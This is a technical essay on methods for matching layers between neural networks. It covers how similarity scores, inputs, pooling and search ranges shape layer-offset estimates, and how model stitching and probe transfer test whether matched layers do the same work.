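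Real models can come close to this. In the middle layers of the transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, two directions accounted for nearly all the variation. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* also reports that spikes in a layer's similarity score tend to accompany increases in the length of its vectors. This doesn't show that length causes the match, but it is a reason to repeat the search with the largest directions removed. Rescaling all dimensions is a less neutral check because it also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise.

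Klabunde and colleagues tested two scores that differ only in preprocessing. Both center the points and rotate one set to fit the other, but one also scales each activation matrix to a fixed overall size. They applied the scores to BERT language models fine-tuned on a sentiment task with different proportions of the labels randomised. On a measure where 1 means perfect separation of the groups, the version without scaling reached 0.86 and the version with scaling reached 0.49. Scaling apparently discarded information about the training contained in the absolute size of the activations.

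### The inputs

Translating one model's inputs can change where two models agree. Wolfram and Schein gave English book passages to one model and German translations of the same passages to another. Overall similarity fell and only a weak diagonal remained, with the middle layers more similar to one another than to early or late layers. Acevedo and colleagues similarly found the closest agreement between translations in the central layers for six language pairs. With identical English text, by contrast, the first layers of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B agreed closely, probably because those layers depend heavily on the words themselves.

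Wolfram and Schein also compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On web text, the two models matched along a strong diagonal at every depth. On prompts from an instruction-following test, the later layers were much less similar, so using only web text would have hidden the main effect of the tuning. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. On 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes, the early layers stayed about as similar as on ordinary photographs, while the later layers diverged. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings, the diagonal disappeared.

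In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) show that the choice of inputs can change a result by more than the effect being measured. They studied 27 ways of representing speech, including pretrained models, simple acoustic features and untrained networks. For each, they compared the distances between vowels with those computed from the vowels' two lowest acoustic resonances, which do not depend on any of the models. In English, pretrained models scored about 0.055 higher than simple acoustic features. Two random selections of five vowels gave estimates of this difference that were 0.146 apart on average. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed the average difference by only 0.005.

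The layers used varied as well as the scores. For HuBERT Large, a speech model with 24 layers, the paper lists layer 5, with a range from 0 to 24, apparently across the fifteen languages in the study. For the speech recogniser Whisper, the range is only 0 to 5. If many layers score almost equally well, small differences between the vowel sets can move the best layer across the whole network, so a wide range doesn't necessarily mean that HuBERT processes each language at a different depth. One untrained copy of HuBERT has the same listed layer and range as the trained model.

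### The similarity score

Two scores can give different best layers for the same pair of models. When Kornblith and colleagues compared copies of one image classifier, linear CKA almost always matched a layer to the one in the same position, while linear regression did so less than half the time, so the two scores must have disagreed in more than half of the cases. Shah and Khosla's transport plans for language models were roughly diagonal, but the best linear maps between the same models formed no clear diagonal.

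Kapoor and colleagues found more agreement between scores. They compared image classifiers of different architectures using one score that allows any rotation and a stricter one that matches individual neurons. The stricter score gave lower values, but both matched early layers with early ones and late layers with late ones. The rotation score also showed this order between two Pythia language models of different depth. However, they present the agreement as heatmaps and do not count how often two scores have their maximum at the same layer. The maxima can be several layers apart even when both heatmaps show the same broad diagonal.

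Khaous and Wisniewski's results suggest why broad agreement between scores can be misleading. Three scores, including CKA, ranked their 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Much of this agreement came from the easy distinction between trained and untrained networks. For English alone, without the controls, the correlations were between 0.64 and 0.86.

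In ReSi, none of the 24 scores did best everywhere. CKA had the best overall rank for language models, but ranked eighth for vision and eleventh for graph neural networks. One test is directly relevant to layer matching because it measures whether similarity declines as two layers of the same model get further apart. The table gives the rank correlation for two of the models, where 1 means that similarity always declines with distance. Neighbour overlap here is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined.

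| Score | BERT | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Linear regression | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| SVCCA | 0.64 | 0.20 |

If a score hardly declines with distance between layers in one model, it is unlikely to precisely locate a match between two models. This test can be too strict, though, because a network's late layers may return to an earlier arrangement, as they did in Wolfram and Schein's experiment with random strings.

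*Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that stricter scores generally separated model families better. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) recovered known groups of models and brain regions best by combining several scores. These results do not settle which score to use to estimate a layer offset, because a score that separates model families well may still be poor at distinguishing neighbouring layers.

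Settings within a score can matter less than the choice of score. Wolfram and Schein varied the number of neighbours k for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and found that the level of similarity changed but the diagonal remained, even at k = 1. Direction may matter more for asymmetric scores. Using the Information Imbalance, Acevedo and colleagues found that late layers generally predict earlier layers better than the reverse. Searching for the layer of B that best predicts a layer of A would therefore favour later layers of B, while searching for the layer of B that A predicts best would favour earlier ones. The same two models could then have a positive offset in one direction and a negative offset in the other.

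### The range of the search

A sweep can only find offsets inside its range. If the highest average is at the edge of the range, the true peak may lie outside it, and the researcher should report the result as a limit instead of an estimate. The spacing of the depth grid also restricts which offsets a sweep can find. A step of 0.05 is 1.6 layers in a 32-layer model and 4 layers in an 80-layer one, so a shift of one or two layers in the larger model can go undetected.

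The range can also favour one model over another. Khaous and Wisniewski compared trained vision models with simple baselines on images generated from known factors, such as position and size. At its best layer, the classifier ResNet-50 scored 0.731, above raw pixels at 0.693. At a relative depth fixed for all models, it scored 0.605, below the pixels. Pixels have only one "layer", so they gained nothing from the search. ResNet-50 also averaged 0.605 when its layer was chosen on eight of the nine test conditions and scored on the ninth, so its lower score may not be due to a poor choice of fixed depth.

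### Choosing before or after seeing the heatmap

Suppose a researcher computes a heatmap from last-token vectors, sees no diagonal, switches to averages and finds a clear one at an offset of +3. Averaging may well be the better choice, but the researcher would probably have stopped at the first heatmap if it had shown a diagonal, so the search covered two pooling methods. Repeating only the final sweep on shuffled inputs will underestimate how often this procedure finds a match by chance. To correct for this, the researcher has to run every setting they tried on each shuffle.

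The same applies to rules that look systematic. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* chooses the combination of layer and pooling method that best predicts brain activity for each model, then uses it in all its other experiments. This avoids choosing new settings for each result. But a score computed on the data used to make the choice partly reflects the search, and measuring how much requires new data.

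Fixing a choice in advance prevents the data from influencing it, so an ordinary test keeps its stated error rate, but the choice may still be wrong. Khaous and Wisniewski registered ten predictions before computing the results. Five were wrong, four were only partly right and one was not tested. Late in the work, they noticed that two models in their self-supervised group had been trained with transcriptions. They kept the group as registered and reported separately how much those two models affected the results, because regrouping after seeing the results could have favoured a preferred conclusion.

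### Running all the defensible settings

Often there is no good reason to prefer one setting. A sensitivity analysis then replaces the single best offset with a distribution:

1. Before looking at any heatmap, list the settings that a knowledgeable critic would accept for the question.
2. Run the same sweep for every combination. Three poolings, two reading points, centering on or off, three scores and three input sets make 108 sweeps, but each model has to process each input set only once.
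3. Convert every result to the same layer numbering and record the best offset, the runner-up and the gap between them.
4. Report how often each offset is best, and which settings it depends on.

Neighbour scores with k = 9, 10 and 11 are nearly the same analysis, so listing all three as separate choices would make the result look more stable than it is.

In this invented example, model A has 24 layers and model B has 28. The researcher varies pooling, inputs and the score, which gives eight sweeps:

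| Pooling | Inputs | Best offset with CKA | Best offset with neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Web text | +1 | +1 |
| Last token | Instruction prompts | +2 | +1 |
| Average | Web text | +3 | +4 |
| Average | Instruction prompts | +4 | +3 |

Across the eight analyses, the best offset was +1 three times, +2 once, +3 twice and +4 twice. The researcher may claim that the best offset was always positive and that it depended mainly on pooling. It was +1 or +2 with the last token and +3 or +4 with averages. Changing the inputs or the score moved it by at most one layer. A researcher who reported only the first row would conclude that B runs one layer behind A, while one who reported only averages on web text would conclude that the lag is three or four layers.

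The median offset, +2.5, would be a poor summary because it falls between two groups of results that may reflect different events. The eight results also don't independently confirm a positive offset, since they all come from the same two models and share inputs. Whether offset 0 can be ruled out depends on the uncertainty within each sweep.

The spread might also mean that no constant offset fits. If these models matched at equal relative depth, the right offset would grow from about 0.2 at A's first layer to 4 at its last. The best constant offset would then be small for a pooling method that produces sharper matches in early layers, and large for one that produces sharper matches in late layers. Running the sweep separately on the first and second halves of A would test this.

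### What to report

The exact version of a model can be hard to recover later. Khaous and Wisniewski used eleven models from a public repository and found two saved revisions of six of them, with no record of which one they had run. Recomputing distances in double precision raised one similarity score from 0.794 to 0.891 and changed the selected layer for one combination of model and language. The errors were largest for networks whose vectors pointed in almost the same direction, such as untrained ones.

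To reproduce an alignment, another researcher needs to know:

- the exact model revisions, tokenizers and numerical precision
- the index of the first layer, whether the search includes the embedding output, the formula for relative depth and the rounding rule
- the reading point within a layer, and whether the last layer's vectors are normalised
- the pooling method, and any tokens left out, such as punctuation or markers for the start of a text
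- any centering, rescaling or removal of dimensions
- the score's formula, with its direction, distance measure, number of neighbours and rule for ties
- the inputs themselves, the rules for including them and how the researcher divided them for selection and testing
- the range of offsets, the smallest number of layer pairs, the depth grid and any random seeds
- every setting tried, including abandoned ones, and which choices came before the first heatmap

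Papers should publish the full similarity matrix with these details, as numbers and not only as a heatmap, so that readers can repeat the sweep with a different range or minimum overlap without running either model.

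## Testing whether matched layers do the same work

Similarity scores compare how two layers arrange the same inputs, not how later layers in either network use that arrangement, so a high score can't establish that the two layers have the same function.

Suppose one direction in a layer of a language model has variance 100 and reflects the topic of a text, while an independent direction has variance 1 and determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. If a researcher sets the second direction to zero for every text, the CKA between the original layer and the altered one is

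CKA = 100² / (100 × √(100² + 1²)) ≈ 0.99995

The two layers look identical under CKA, but the later layers can no longer choose between "is" and "are". CKA can also make layers look different when they could do the same work, since stretching some axes can lower CKA even though the next layer could undo the stretch.

In a functional test, the researcher feeds activations from one model into the other model's later layers (model stitching) or into a probe built for the other model.

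### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut model A, the sender, after layer i and keep the front part. Cut model B, the receiver, after layer j and keep the back part.
2. Put a small connector T between them, usually a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, which converts A's activations to the width of B's.
3. Freeze the weights of both models and train only T.
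4. Run new inputs through the stitched network and compare its performance with that of the unmodified model B.

If B classifies 94% of test images correctly and the stitched network classifies 91%, the relative accuracy is 0.97. For language models, the increase in next-token prediction error is a natural equivalent. In a transformer, the same connector converts the vector at every token position, so both language models have to split the text into the same tokens.

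*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two main ways to train the connector. Task-loss matching adjusts T until the stitched network gives the correct labels or reproduces B's outputs. Direct matching brings the converted activations as close as possible to B's own activations after layer j, without using the outputs. Csordás and colleagues used direct matching without step 4 when they fitted linear maps between two Qwen models.

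Geometric similarity and stitching error are related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the stitched network's error from kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. The bound limits how large the error can be, but it doesn't show that the two layers have the same role.

A stitching sweep repeats the procedure for every pair of layers and records the relative accuracies in a matrix. Swapping sender and receiver gives a second matrix. The sweep takes far more compute than a CKA heatmap because most versions train a separate connector for each cell. For *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) computed about 40,000 connectors for small image classifiers, and the whole project took more than 1.5 years of GPU time.

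### Connectors that work between distant layers

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak popularized stitching as a measure of similarity in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). They found that networks with the same architecture, trained in different ways, could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy. They took this as support for the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and expected networks with very different representations to fail the test. But they connected only layers in the same position, so their results could not show whether other positions would have worked as well.

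In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers, to sort images into ten classes. They then stitched all 256 ordered pairs of networks at every combination of residual blocks. Accuracy was high whenever the sender layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver layer or deeper, however far apart the two were, so the high scores filled a triangle on one side of the diagonal. They had expected each sender layer to work with only one or two receiver layers, which would have given a diagonal. The triangle also appeared between an 18-layer and a 34-layer network.

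One explanation is that a late sender layer already encodes the image's class, so the connector only has to pass the class on in a form the receiver can process, even if the receiver repeats some of the computation. Connecting an early sender layer to a late receiver layer skips the computation in between, which a simple connector can't perform. Hernandez and colleagues also suggest that the connector might produce activations that are unlike those the receiver normally gets but still lead to the right label. Their measurements of this were inconclusive.

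Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer of a receiving network to tell the layer's normal activations from unusual ones. When they trained connectors on the labels, the detectors could in most cases completely separate the converted activations from the real ones. Connectors trained by direct matching gave high accuracy only when the converted activations resembled the real ones.

They also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test, which measures how often a method matches a layer to the one in the same position in another network. They added an easier version in which every layer should match itself.

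| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, small vision transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-loss matching often rated some other layer as a better match than the layer itself, even though training started from the direct-matching solution, which passes this test. Near-ties probably explain part of the failure, because if nearly all connectors reach about the same accuracy, tiny differences decide which layer ranks first.

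Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, but the last column shows that neither kind of stitching locates transformer layers much better than chance. With 12 layers to choose from, guessing would be right 8% of the time.

### Stitching unrelated information

A connector can also succeed when the two models have learned to use different information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed this with images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The researchers trained the receiver to recognise digits while the background colours varied at random, and trained one sender only on plain patches of colour. They trained and tested the connector on images in which each digit always had the same background colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

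Information about shape might still have leaked through the sender, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They stitched the colour model into a classifier of greyscale digits, trained and tested the connector on plain patches of colour, and reached 100% accuracy at every layer. The connector had learned to map a colour such as red to activations that the receiver classifies as a particular digit.

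The sender can even be random noise instead of a network. Smith and colleagues generated a cluster of random vectors for each class and fed them through a connector into an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was below 5% when the noise entered before the first or second block of layers, 97% before the third, and 100% after that. The classifier's accuracy on real images was 76%.

In another test, they stitched a digit classifier to itself but moved every label up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitching also worked, especially in later layers, although the network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart.

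These results give reason to doubt that two layers capture the same information just because a connector works between them. Smith and colleagues think the connectors succeeded mainly because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters, which a connector can map to whichever regions the receiver assigns to each class. This may be harder for next-token prediction, which has no single set of classes, but the experiments did not include language models.

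Failure is easier to interpret than success, but it is still ambiguous because, as Smith and colleagues point out, training may have missed a good connector. Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed task-loss stitch as evidence against functional similarity. This seems reasonable if several training runs fail, since the connector was free to use any route to the right label.

### A stricter test

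Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reply to Smith and colleagues by changing the inputs on which the connector learns:

1. Take a training image x and run it through the front part of A.
2. Start with an image of random noise, x′, and adjust its pixels until A's activations at layer i are almost the same as for x.
3. Train the connector on the altered images, using B's own response to x′ as the target.
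4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If B relies on the same features as A, it will also respond similarly to x and x′, and the connector will learn much the same conversion as it would from ordinary images. If B uses something that A does not, it will respond differently to x′, and the connector will learn a conversion that fails on ordinary images. The method does not work if the connector is trained on labels, because A's activations and the label are almost unchanged and the connector never learns how B responds.

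Athanasiadis and colleagues tested senders that were increasingly different from a receiver trained on ordinary photographs. The most different sender had learned to classify images by the colour of a few added pixels. With ordinary stitching, even this sender agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers, whichever training method they used, so direct matching does not fully answer the objection. With the altered images, the pixel-based sender's agreement quickly fell to chance, while a copy of the receiver trained from different random starting weights did much better.

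The reply fixes the specific failures that Smith and colleagues found, and the pattern held for other architectures, including vision transformers. But Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of functional similarity to show which method is right. They also studied only image classifiers, and their main comparisons connect layers in the same position, so it is unknown how well the method can locate a match. The method would be hard to apply to text as it stands, because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually.

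### Moving a probe from one model to another

Probe transfer is a less demanding test than stitching. A researcher trains a probe on one layer of the target model, converts the source model's activations to that layer's space, and applies the probe without retraining it. A good score shows that the conversion preserves the property the probe detects.

Sudakov and colleagues used this to test MATCHA, their learned map between all layers of two models. They trained a linear probe at every layer of the target model to detect hallucinations, meaning wrong answers, on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They kept the probe that did best on validation data and applied it to the converted activations. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

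| Direction | MATCHA | Equal relative depth | Optimal transport | CKA-derived weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal depth | 0.683 | 0.646 | 0.642 | 0.549 |
| Deeper to shallower | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.639 | 0.593 |
| Shallower to deeper | 0.693 | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.597 |

Sudakov and colleagues call the last two groups "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger", but they sorted the models by number of layers. The 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B therefore counts as bigger than the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B.

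From shallower to deeper models, the probe ranks about 69 in 100 pairs of answers correctly with MATCHA, compared with 66 with relative depth. From deeper to shallower models, MATCHA's gain is only 0.004, which could easily be noise because the standard deviation between its training runs is 0.007. The gain is largest between models of equal depth, where it can't come from handling differences in depth better.

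Optimal transport scored nearly as well as relative depth here, although it had almost completely failed to retrieve the right prompt in the same study. A linear probe uses only one direction, and the AUC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, so a conversion can lose most of a layer's content and still score well.

A probe can also transfer for reasons unrelated to the layers' function. If it partly detects question difficulty, it will score fairly well after any conversion that preserves information about difficulty. To judge an AUC of 0.69, a researcher needs to know how well the target's probe does on the target's own activations and how well a probe trained directly on the source would do. The probe comes from only one target layer, so the result tests only one row of the layer map.

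### Similarity and transfer in six small models

An independent researcher new to the field compared similarity scores with functional transfer in six language models, in work that has not been peer reviewed. The models had about 1 to 3 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. For five pairs of models, the researcher used 10,000 texts to measure debiased CKA between layers at nine evenly spaced relative depths. Debiased CKA leaves out each input's dot product with itself.

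The two Llama models had a maximum score of 0.91 and an average of 0.61 over the 81 layer pairs. For the four model pairs from different families, the maximum was between 0.18 and 0.22, and the average between 0.05 and 0.11. Shuffling the inputs 500 times never produced a maximum as high as the real one. The Llama models' maximum came from the very start of both networks, probably because they share a tokenizer and have similar embeddings.

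The researcher then fitted linear maps on general text and used them to transfer probes between models. Between the Llama models, a probe that recognised sports news was 97% accurate after the transfer, compared with 98.6% for a probe trained directly on the target model. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, transferred probes were 71% accurate for sports news, 64% for toxic text, and close to the 50% chance level for sentiment.

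Low similarity therefore went with poor transfer, but only one pair from each group had a transfer test, which is too few to establish a trend. Some results also suggest technical problems. Between Gemma and Qwen, a map fitted on the news texts themselves performed at chance, worse than the general map.

A test of next-token prediction between the same two models reached only 4.9%, and the researcher put the ceiling at 10.3%, the rate at which the models' predictions agreed. But probes on each model's own activations were 67% and 75% accurate, so they would have agreed at least 42% of the time if both had been predicting the same tokens. The texts or token positions were probably not properly matched, which makes the 4.9% weak evidence about the layers.

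The study also chose layer 18 of Gemma and layer 23 of Qwen because they had the highest CKA, and it ran the transfer only on that pair. Without tests at other layers, we can't know whether the pair with the highest CKA was the best place to connect the models or whether almost any pair would have worked as well.

### Testing the wrong offsets

A claim that two models match at a particular offset needs the same functional test at offsets that should be worse. The random layer plans used with optimal transport served a similar purpose for reconstruction. For stitching, the control has five steps:

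1. Choose the offset from similarity scores on one set of inputs, then set those inputs aside.
2. Fix a layer of the receiver, so that every test uses the same remaining layers.
3. Connect it to the sender layer at the chosen offset, to the layers on either side, and to a distant layer in each direction.
4. Train all the connectors in the same way, with equal capacity, and measure performance on new inputs.
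5. Repeat with other receiver layers, with new training runs, and with the two models' roles swapped.

A connector's capacity can determine the result. In the transfer between the Llama models, the sports probe was at chance when the map could carry only four independent directions, and 97% accurate when it could carry 128. If the sender's layers differ in width, the connectors should all have the same limit on the number of directions. Hernandez and colleagues added untrained networks as senders to check that the connectors could not perform the task without a trained sender. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* likewise proposes using a randomly initialised sender to gauge unwanted learning.

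Suppose a similarity search between a 32-layer model A and a 36-layer model B has selected offset +3. The receiver is B from layer 20 onwards, so the matching sender layer is A's layer 17. The distant offsets, −7 and +13, use A's layers 27 and 7. These are four invented results, in relative accuracy:

| Result | −7 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
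| Peak at the chosen offset | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Peak elsewhere | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| One-sided | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

If accuracy is about the same at every offset, the result does not support an offset of +3, however high the accuracy is there. The connector may be too powerful, the task may need only information that every layer contains, or the layers may really be interchangeable. Using an untrained sender tests the first possibility, and using a harder task tests the second.

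**A peak at the chosen offset** supports the claim. It shows that a simple connector can convert what the sender's layer 17 contains into what the receiver needs, and that this works less well with other layers. If +2 and +4 had also scored 0.96 and both distant offsets had scored far lower, depth would still matter, but the researcher could locate the match only to within a layer or two. Even a sharp peak doesn't show whether the models computed the information in the same way.

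**A peak elsewhere** means that the similarity score and the functional test disagree. The score may have followed a few high-variance directions that the receiver hardly uses. But stitching is also biased towards later sender layers, as the triangle in the ResNet sweep showed, and here those layers give smaller offsets. Swapping the models makes B the sender, so the bias then shifts the peak towards larger offsets. If the peak stays at +1 after the swap, +1 is probably the better functional match. If it moves above +3, the bias is the more likely cause. A one-sided result needs the same check.

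A researcher who switches to +1 after seeing these results needs to test it again on new inputs.
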